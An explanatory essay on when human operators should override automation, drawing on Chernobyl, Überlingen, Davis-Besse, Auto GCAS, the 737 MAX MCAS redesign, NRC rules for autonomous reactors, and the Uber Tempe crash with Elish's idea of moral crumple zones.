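Operators sometimes override automation that would have coped without them. At Three Mile Island, the crew throttled an emergency cooling system that would have saved the core. On Air France flight 447, by contrast, the co-pilots had to fly by hand because the autopilot had disconnected. If operators wrongly override automation often enough, giving them more authority makes a plant or an aircraft less safe.

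### Chernobyl

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a safety feature. If the plant lost its power supply, the turbine would keep spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use its momentum to run the cooling pumps. The feature had failed a test on another unit in 1982, and Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without undergoing that test.

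The Chernobyl reactor, an RBMK, used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, which raised the power and boiled more water. Other effects normally outweighed this feedback, but not in the state the core had reached that night.

The operators began reducing power early on 25 April. At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10. At 00:28, during a switch between automatic regulators, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30, for reasons that remain unclear. The test plan called for 700. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the operators had to pull out more control rods to raise the power. They reached 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

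A written limit on the reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core, should have stopped the operators. The rules required an immediate shutdown below 15, and a calculation after the accident put the margin at 8. The operators probably did not know the figure, because the computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. They thought the limit existed to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that a low margin also strengthened the steam feedback and undermined the emergency shutdown.

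The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods down into the core. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up in the lower part of the core before the absorber had gone far enough into the top to compensate. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so pushing out the water took roughly

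1.25 / 0.4 ≈ 3 seconds

and full insertion took 18. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

The shutdown would have cut the reaction strongly with a margin of 30 rods, but with only 7, according to calculations made after the accident, the rods added to the reaction for the first eight seconds. Engineers had found this effect in late 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and in Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the operating rules never included that limit.

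In 1986, Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers found this plausible, but they revised their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), which put much more weight on the reactor's design.

The revision changed the account of the disabled protections in particular. Operators at Chernobyl could bypass some automatic trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. The chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling, as the test plan required, and the advisers concluded that this had not affected the accident. Normal procedures also required the operators to block a trip that shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. In 1986 the advisers wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 they thought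 it might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have inserted the same control rods.

The advisers still called critical actions by the crew "most ill judged", above all its decision to change the test on the spot when it could not reach the planned power. The crew had also run the reactor for about 11 hours without emergency cooling, most of that time because of the postponement. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, pointed to rewards that favoured production over safety and a long-standing habit of reaching the goal at all costs.

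Nobody has established why the operator pressed the button. The commission found nothing in the records of the previous half minute that required it. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but the pumps were also slowing down, which would have produced more steam. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed the advisers' claim that the high flow of coolant had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had an interest in the verdict, and his objection does not affect the finding about the rods.

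The jumper wires let people switch off protections without fully knowing their purpose. In this case, switching them off made little difference. The limit that mattered most was a number in a rule book, so the operators could break it without bypassing anything. They then lost their last means of control because, for a few seconds, the shutdown button did the opposite of what everyone in the control room expected.

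### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

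TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's to descend. At almost the same moment, a Swiss controller, who could not see this advice, instructed the Tupolev to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the crew did not answer until he repeated the instruction 14 seconds later. The timeline in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that one of the crew pointed out that TCAS said to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

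The Tupolev and the 757 both descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan needed the 757 to stay level, and TCAS's needed the Tupolev to climb. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height and each changes it by 25 feet per second for 25 seconds. If they go in opposite directions, the vertical distance between them is

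2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 feet

If they go in the same direction, it is zero. Each crew therefore needs to know which instruction the other will follow, and giving either captain more authority would not have provided that information.

The rules at the time did not settle the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted them differently. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin urged all crews to follow the system's advice, and one of its examples was an earlier incident in which a controller had told a crew to do the opposite.

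Today a crew follows TCAS even if the controller instructs otherwise. The crew tells the controller it is doing so, and the controller stops directing the aircraft until the conflict is over. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a training site run by a pilot, notes that American crews had always flown this way and that ICAO now agrees. The rule has exceptions, such as when following the advice would stall the aircraft or fly it into the ground.

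TCAS gets priority because it coordinates both aircraft directly, while a controller has to work from a radar picture that updates more slowly and talk to each crew in turn. The controller at Überlingen was also covering two screens, with his phones and a warning system out of service. The Tupolev's crew had less than a minute to choose between conflicting instructions from two sources that were both supposed to keep them apart from other aircraft, so they were not simply preferring their own judgement to a machine's.

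### The wrong buttons at Davis-Besse

In 1985, an operator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio disabled a safety system by trying to start it manually a few seconds before the automation would have.

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June, one of the plant's two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor tripped 30 seconds later. Two steam valves then closed when they should not have, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. The steam generators in a plant of this type can boil dry in as little as five minutes. An automatic system would start the auxiliary pumps once the water fell to a set level. However, the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) explains that the operator was trained to trip by hand any system he expected to trip automatically. He got the shift supervisor's permission and went to a panel at the back of the control room.

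The operator meant to signal low water level, which required the fourth of five identical pairs of buttons at knee height. He pressed the top pair instead, which signalled low steam pressure. Low pressure indicates a broken steam pipe, and the automation is designed to isolate any steam generator with that fault. Because he had signalled low pressure in both steam generators, the automation isolated both of them.

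He had very little to gain by acting early. One of the system's two channels had tripped correctly by itself four seconds before he pressed the buttons. The other reached its trip point five seconds afterwards, but by then the false low-pressure signal had priority.

The supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. The NRC's investigators concluded that it would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked. But the valves to the steam generators failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps shut down because their turbines were running too fast. Operators ran to locked rooms elsewhere in the plant, opened the valves and worked on the pumps by hand. The assistant shift supervisor got a spare pump ready in about 4 minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through it. The plant had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes but suffered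 no major damage.

Manual action therefore caused one of the night's problems and solved several others. Taking away the operators' authority would have prevented the slip, but it would have left nobody to open the valves. The investigators suggested a simpler remedy for the slip, a single labelled button to start the auxiliary feedwater.

### Automation that acts without asking

A system that waits for approval cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they do not notice the ground. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

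The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that 75 percent of deaths in the F-16 fighter come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. Taken together, the figures imply that it could prevent

0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74

or about three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is the developer's estimate, but there are also confirmed rescues. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a cockpit video of the fourth. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A slightly higher count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, had reached 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by November 2024. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16.

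The pilot can still override the system, according to Defence Blog. This is closest to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, which allows a veto, although the pilot may have very little time to use it. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. A pilot who was in control would normally have pulled up before the system acts, so the two should seldom conflict.

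MCAS also acted without the pilots' approval, but the pilots were conscious and pulling against it, and it relied on one faulty sensor. Auto GCAS could also pull up unnecessarily if its position data or terrain map were wrong. The counts of saved pilots don't include unnecessary recoveries, so they don't measure how often the system interferes with pilots.

Similar automation is now used in civil aviation. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a CBS News report about a twin-engine Beechcraft whose pilots had reported losing cabin pressure over Colorado. The Autoland system activated automatically and landed the aircraft.

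### When an override helps

Suppose the automation gives a wrong command in a share p of cases. Operators override a share d of the wrong commands and a share f of the right ones. If a bad command and a bad override do equal harm, and a good override prevents the harm, then letting operators override makes the system safer only when

p · d > (1 − p) · f

Say the automation is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000 and operators catch 8 of them. (These numbers are invented.) Then f has to stay below

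8 / 990 ≈ 0.8 percent

Operators who reject 5 percent of the correct commands prevent 8 accidents and cause about 50.

Operators can do much better than this if they override only when they have information the automation lacks. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the technicians on the ground suspected that sensors had frozen, which the computers could not detect. Given that information, the chance that the automation was wrong rose from 1 percent to near certainty. At Überlingen, by contrast, the controller had less information than TCAS about what the 757 was about to do.

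The operator also has to be able to predict what the override will do. The crew at Chernobyl could not, because the designers had withheld how the control rods behaved. The pilot of Asiana flight 214 pulled back the thrust levers without realising that the autothrottle would then stop controlling his speed. At Davis-Besse, the panel made it easy for the operator to command something other than what he intended.

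A mistaken override is less harmful if the operator can undo it. The captain of the Lion Air flight from Denpasar could try the cutout switches because he could also restore the power. In the example, if operators could reverse nine in ten of their mistaken overrides before any harm resulted, f could rise to about 8 percent. But they have to notice the mistake first, and the crew at Three Mile Island did not notice theirs in time.

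In an emergency, the operator may not have time to check any of this. If the automation is plainly flying the aircraft into the ground, a pilot may have to act without being sure that the action will work or can be undone. When two aircraft are about to collide, neither crew has time to find out what the other is doing, so regulators decided in advance how the crews should respond.

### Judging an override afterwards

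Investigators usually know whether the automation was right, but the operator had to decide without knowing. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely various outcomes of historical events had been. Those told the supposed outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that participants rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse if the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

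Hindsight makes two opposite errors look easier to avoid than they were. If a crew overrode automation that was right, as at Überlingen, its advice afterwards seems like the one thing they should have listened to, and if they trusted automation or a warning that was wrong, the contrary evidence stands out. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had a correct TCAS instruction, and the captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a stick shaker warning of a stall that was not happening, but neither alert came with any sign of whether it was correct.

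Investigators also have far more time than the operator, who has to respond as the accident unfolds. The Soviet commission on Chernobyl quoted an American account of Three Mile Island, according to which engineers may spend hours or even weeks on the first minute of an accident.

During a 1985 emergency at Davis-Besse, the procedure required the shift supervisor to cool the reactor by injecting water directly and letting it escape through a relief valve if both steam generators were dry. This would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and shut the plant for days of cleaning. He held off, hoping that his colleagues would get the pumps running. The plant's records show that both steam generators met the procedure's definition of dry at 1:48:51, but the display that should have made this clear was out of order, and the operators did not know. Water from the spare pump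 began to flow at 1:51:30, less than three minutes later. His decision turned out well, but if the pump had failed to start, the same records would have shown that he did not follow the procedure while the reactor overheated.

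## How designers and regulators secure the ability to intervene

After the 1985 emergency at Davis-Besse, the NRC's investigators suggested a single labelled button. It would have prevented the operator's slip, but it would not have opened the stuck valves or repaired the faulty display. A design measure usually protects only one of the conditions for intervening, so designers have to know which one is at risk.

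### Measures for each condition

Designers can limit the automation's power to what the operator can counteract, so that it cannot undo the operator's command. They work out the largest movement the automation could command by mistake, then check that a person of ordinary strength could hold the machine steady with the normal controls. The automation's speed also matters, because an operator whose trim motor runs slower than the automation's keeps falling behind.

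An independent cutoff covers cases where that limit fails or allows too much. It should work without the computer it switches off and leave the operator's own controls working. The 737 MAX's cutout switches met only the first requirement, because they also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

Displays should show what the equipment has done as well as what it was told to do. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review applications, lists several regulations that address gaps in what the Three Mile Island crew could see. These regulations require indications of relief-valve position, core cooling and auxiliary feedwater flow. With a flow reading, the operators could have noticed at once that no water was reaching the steam generators, even if they missed the lights for the closed valves.

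An early and gradual handover gives the operator time to understand the problem before having to solve it. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by applying more and more roll control, which hid the growing imbalance from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. If the autopilot had warned the crew when it had used half its available roll control, they could have corrected the imbalance while the autopilot was still engaged.

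Operators maintain their skill at taking over from automation through practice. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 faced. Where even a practised operator could not act in time, designers have to automate the response, as they do with emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors.

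### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA (2022) treated the original system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the size of those commands as three separate safety issues. Boeing changed the software to address each one.

MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, which may differ by at most 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by 59 on Ethiopian 302, so the new software would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight. With only two sensors, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong, so they switch MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

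MCAS also no longer resets when the pilots use their trim switches. The FAA describes the new rule as one activation per high angle-of-attack event, so MCAS can act again only after the measured angle has dropped below the threshold. The invented crew from the earlier example restored 1.5 degrees of every 2.5-degree command, so three commands left them 3 degrees out of trim. Under the new rule, they would face only one command and end up 1 degree out.

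The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots no longer have to find the right switch within seconds. According to the training company Sassofia (2020), which restates the FAA's findings, pilots must still be able to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone after any MCAS command.

The three changes back one another up. Suppose both sensors froze at the same false high angle, much as two of the three vanes agreed on Lufthansa 1829. The comparison would not detect the fault, and MCAS would trim nose-down, but only once, and the pilots could hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column.

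A failed sensor can still set off a false stick shaker and conflicting speed readings. The FAA's directive, summarised in the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, therefore also requires a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing revised eight emergency and abnormal procedures, and European regulators let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts evaluated the redesign to help the agency decide whether to approve it.

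### How the NRC reviews a control room

US regulations require a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human-factors principles. NRC staff judge this mainly with NUREG-0711, which divides the designer's work into 12 elements, from managing the programme to monitoring crews after the plant opens. Applicants may use another method if they explain how it meets the regulations. The staff also review changes to existing plants, especially those that replace an automatic action with a manual one.

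One of the early elements is function allocation, in which designers list what the plant must do to stay safe, such as supplying the steam generators with water, and decide whether people, automation or both will do it. In the NRC-sponsored review *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) share Hawley and colleagues' concern that operators get whatever tasks are left over after automation. Designers have a financial incentive to automate more, since labour makes up more than half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. Under NUREG-0711, designers should justify the allocation and include the work of monitoring and backing up the automation.

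Task analysis then breaks each human task into steps. For each step, the designers ask what prompts the operator to act, what the operator needs to know, which control to use, how long the step takes and what else is happening at the time. At Davis-Besse, one step would have been to choose among five identical pairs of buttons, and the designers would likely have noticed that an operator could press the wrong pair.

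Some actions get closer attention because the plant's safety depends on them. NRC reviewers identify these actions from the analysis of what happens if the digital protection system fails, the accident analysis, and the probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various combinations of failures are to damage the core.

Integrated system validation comes late in the process. Crews of operators who had no part in the design use the real procedures in a full simulator to handle normal operation, equipment faults and accidents. The designers set the pass criteria in advance. In a loss-of-feedwater scenario, for example, the crew might have to restore the flow before the steam generators boil dry. Observers also assess the crew's workload and awareness of the plant's state. If a crew fails because of the design, the designers have to correct the design and test it again.

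### Certifying aircraft before and after the MAX

Section 25.672 of Title 14 covers automatic systems that an airliner needs to meet the handling requirements. If a failure could be dangerous if the pilot didn't know about it, the aircraft must give a clear warning. The pilot must be able to begin counteracting a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. After any single failure, the aircraft must remain safely controllable.

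The original MCAS could look acceptable under this rule if each activation counted separately. A pilot could counter the first command with the column or the trim switches, and could turn the system off with the cutout switches. The trouble was that MCAS activated repeatedly, and the same failed sensor had also set off other warnings.

Section 25.1302, added in 2013, deals more directly with the crew. Cockpit equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, give pilots the information they need for their tasks, and let them intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Manufacturers must show that trained pilots can use the equipment safely, both on its own and with the rest of the cockpit. These requirements come close to requiring effective authority, but they do not specify how quickly a manufacturer may assume pilots will respond.

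There was early evidence against Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly. The British engineering group SCSC recounts that in 2012 one test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The pilot judged the result catastrophic because the aircraft's excessive speed could not be controlled. This was one pilot in one trial, but such a slow response would have been unsafe even if pilots responded quickly on average.

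In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations:

1. Make Boeing reassess the MAX's failures wherever it had assumed an immediate, correct response, taking every alert into account, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other airliners certified in the United States.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation.
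4. Develop ways to check assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions already there.
6. Develop standards for systems that tell pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said that fixing MCAS was not enough because the FAA was still certifying other aircraft with the process that had approved the original design. The NTSB cannot make rules, so changing that process was up to the FAA and Congress.

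The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also directs the agency to require that safety assessments consider realistic pilot response times. After two years, the act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that helps crews decide what to deal with first.

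Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not certified by that deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, Congress required MAX aircraft to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to modify the aircraft they already fly.

The FAA issued two relevant rules in 2024, and both took effect that year. One requires large aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal programme for finding hazards and acting on them. The other makes safety assessments more consistent across an airliner's systems and sets stricter requirements for hidden failures, which nobody notices until something else fails. The second rule generally applies to designs submitted after it took effect, so most aircraft in service in 2026 were certified under older rules.

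Neither rule provides measurements of how pilots respond. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), a Transportation Department review found that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data". Without such data, a manufacturer can follow an improved procedure and still assume that pilots will respond faster than they do.

### What the tests miss

A validation exercise can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Boeing's test pilots experienced the stabiliser movement without the stick shaker and the other warnings, and the design passed. Nobody would have thought to test the combination of data spikes that occurred on Qantas flight 72 unless they already suspected the flaw in the filtering rules. It would help if people outside the design team wrote some of the scenarios, although they too can include only failures they can imagine.

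The number of crews is another limit. Suppose six crews attempt a scenario and all succeed. If 39 percent of crews would normally fail it, six successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty:

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

To rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the plant would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, and few plants have that many crews. Timing the crews gives more information than counting passes, because six crews who finish with 20 minutes to spare are better evidence than six who finish with one minute to spare.

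Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner and two colleagues presented airline pilots with stalls, wind shear and engine failures, both in the familiar form used in training and as surprises. The pilots handled the familiar versions as they had practised, but they responded to the surprises more slowly and less consistently. Examiners can vary the timing of failures and include long uneventful stretches, but they cannot easily reproduce the months of routine work that come before a real emergency.

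### Automation that adjusts its share of the work

Adaptive automation changes how much it does while the operator is working. It might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and hand it back when the workload drops. The trigger can be a plant event, a missed step, or a physiological measurement such as heart rate. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to switch. The two approaches differ in who holds what the HAVEit framework calls change authority.

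An adaptive system forms a feedback loop with the operator, and like other feedback loops, it can oscillate. Suppose a hypothetical system takes over a task when a workload score rises above 70, and each task adds 15 points. At a score of 75 it takes the task, which lowers the score to 60, so it hands the task back and the score returns to 75. The operator keeps gaining and losing the same task. Separate thresholds prevent this switching. If the system takes the task above 80 and returns it below 50, a score of 82 drops to 67, and the system keeps the task until the operator's other work eases enough to bring the score below 50.

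Temporarily returning an automated task to its operator might preserve some of the benefits of manual work. Parasuraman and two colleagues reported in 1996 that people who took over a task they had been monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of a session were later better at noticing when its automation failed. The laboratory experiment showed an effect on attention within a session, but it did not test whether such breaks would protect a skill over years.

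O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the published research, consulted specialists and visited a nuclear plant designer that was developing adaptive systems. They found that such systems generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. The systems also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, though the evidence for this was limited. The systems worked better when they followed the etiquette of a good crew member, such as not interrupting at a bad moment.

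The review found little guidance on how to divide the work or design the details of adaptive systems, and called for experience with them in actual operation. Until researchers have that experience, mode confusion remains a serious worry. An operator who forgets which tasks are theirs can leave a task with nobody in control, and an adaptive system reassigns tasks without any action by the operator and tends to do so when the operator is busiest.

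### Reactors that need no operator action

Some designers of advanced reactors want to remove the need for intervention. In their designs, natural processes such as gravity and convection cool the core after a shutdown, so no one has to start a pump. The NRC's Part 53 allows for such plants. It took effect on 29 April 2026 through the agency's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

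The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets out five criteria for these plants. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and the risk assessment must confirm this. The function allocation must not rely on operators for any safety function. Credible human errors must not be able to disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not create a need for manual operation. Finally, the analysis must not find any human action that the plant needs as an extra layer of defence.

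The criterion on human errors limits operators as well as designers. If a plant met it, no credible mistake could defeat the plant's cooling the way the crew's mistake did at Three Mile Island. The plant's operators would therefore have less effective authority over the safety systems than that crew had.

Generally licensed reactor operators would still have important duties. The rule on their qualifications, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), requires them to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergencies, direct other staff and start a shutdown "from necessary locations". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they can also approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence, as senior operators do elsewhere. They may therefore authorise actions not covered by the safety analysis, even though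 that analysis does not rely on them.

Another proposal, Part 57, would apply to microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Applicants would have to show that a severe accident would expose a person off-site to no more than 1 rem of radiation, and keep the nuclear material in the reactor below 10 metric tons. The NRC says the rule would let applicants include features for remote or autonomous operation. POWER Magazine adds that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet. Comments closed on 15 June 2026, and the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gives 23 November as an executive order's deadline for the final rule.

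In *Part 57*, a commentary generally critical of the NRC, Devanney welcomes the possibility of a plant with nobody on site and no simulator of its own. In *Can the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Match Regulation to Risk?*, Stein (2026) also supports matching the rules to the risk, but argues that the NRC has to explain its assumptions about operation. The NRC had identified reduced crews at small modular reactors as a potential safety issue by 2012, before these proposals.

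Remote operation makes the communication link part of the control path. If the link fails, the operator keeps the nominal authority to shut the reactor down but has lost the means, so the plant has to reach a safe state by itself. A fleet operator may also run out of attention. Suppose each of ten reactors independently needs attention 1 percent of the time. Two or more would need it at once for

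1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4 percent

of the time. But a storm or a fault in shared software could affect all ten together, and the operator would then be most overloaded when the reactors most needed watching.

The argument for giving these operators little authority to intervene is that it limits the harm they can do. A shutdown control is consistent with this argument, because an unnecessary shutdown usually only reduces output. The main reason for keeping people more involved, which O'Hara and Higgins also give, is that someone has to handle events the designers did not foresee, as the workers at Davis-Besse did in 1985.

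The operator's shutdown control adds little protection if the safety analysis is right, and may not be enough if it is wrong. At Fukushima Daiichi, the reactors tripped automatically, but decay heat still melted the cores. In such a case, an operator would need to know how hot the core was and have some way of cooling it. This need is weaker for a microreactor that holds little fuel and sheds heat easily, and the National Law Review notes that the NRC proposed its 10-ton limit partly to restrict decay heat. Leaving the operator with only a shutdown control is harder to justify for larger plants under Part 53, which has no such limit.

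## Who is held responsible, and what the law asks of human oversight

An operator whose only control is a shutdown switch can do little to change the course of an accident, but the public may still blame that operator first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame for something they had limited power to influence, which protects the technology's reputation. The double bind describes an operator's position before anything goes wrong, whereas Elish's term describes what happens afterwards to the operator's reputation and sometimes their liberty.

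### How blame reaches the operator

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing it primarily to human error. An Associated Press story on the NRC's findings led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed. Elish notes that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error, although the term could also cover errors by designers and managers.

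She found the same emphasis after Air France flight 447. CNN's story on the final report opened by saying that the pilots did not know how to react. Much further down, it mentioned that Airbus had known about icing in the airspeed probes and was already replacing them. When the A320, the first fly-by-wire Airbus, was new, a newspaper had said its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

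Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Some details in her account make the operators look more helpless than they were. She writes that no indicator in the Three Mile Island control room showed the closed feedwater valves, but the President's Commission found two lights that did, one of them under a maintenance tag. She also describes the autopilot on an Airbus as overruling the pilot in normal law. The limits on the pilot come from the envelope protection, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Her evidence is news coverage of accidents she chose, so it cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame.

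She does give a case where they did not. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician would give another. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, and by then investigators had spent months on the causes and had blamed the manufacturer.

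Based on this contrast, Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. They are also more likely when the machine worked as designed, because there is no broken part to blame. Her article covers public blame, not legal liability, but two later court cases allow a comparison of the two.

### The safety driver in Tempe

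On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency.

Within days, television stations were repeating a clip from a camera inside the car that showed Vasquez glancing down into her lap and then gasping. The Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. The chief spoke without an investigators' report, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) did not come out until twenty months later.

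According to the report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other" and back. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and to let the operator take over if it was real. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe.

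A rough calculation shows what this cost. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, the car was about 77 feet away when the software recognised the emergency. The hardest braking Uber allowed was 0.71 g, or 22.8 feet per second squared. Applied at once, it would have reduced the speed at impact to about

√(64.5² − 2 × 22.8 × 77) ≈ 25 feet per second

or 17 mph. The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph. (The true figure would be somewhat above 17, because brakes take a moment to build up force.)

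The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid possible interference between the radars. When a British test centre re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The road was lit, nothing blocked the view, and the brake pedal worked. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

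She could have stopped the car if she had been watching, so her position differed from that of the Qantas captain, whose stick had no effect, and the Lion Air crew, who had never heard of MCAS. Elish's article, written before the final report, gives an incomplete account because it presents the case mainly as one of flawed software and an unreasonable job.

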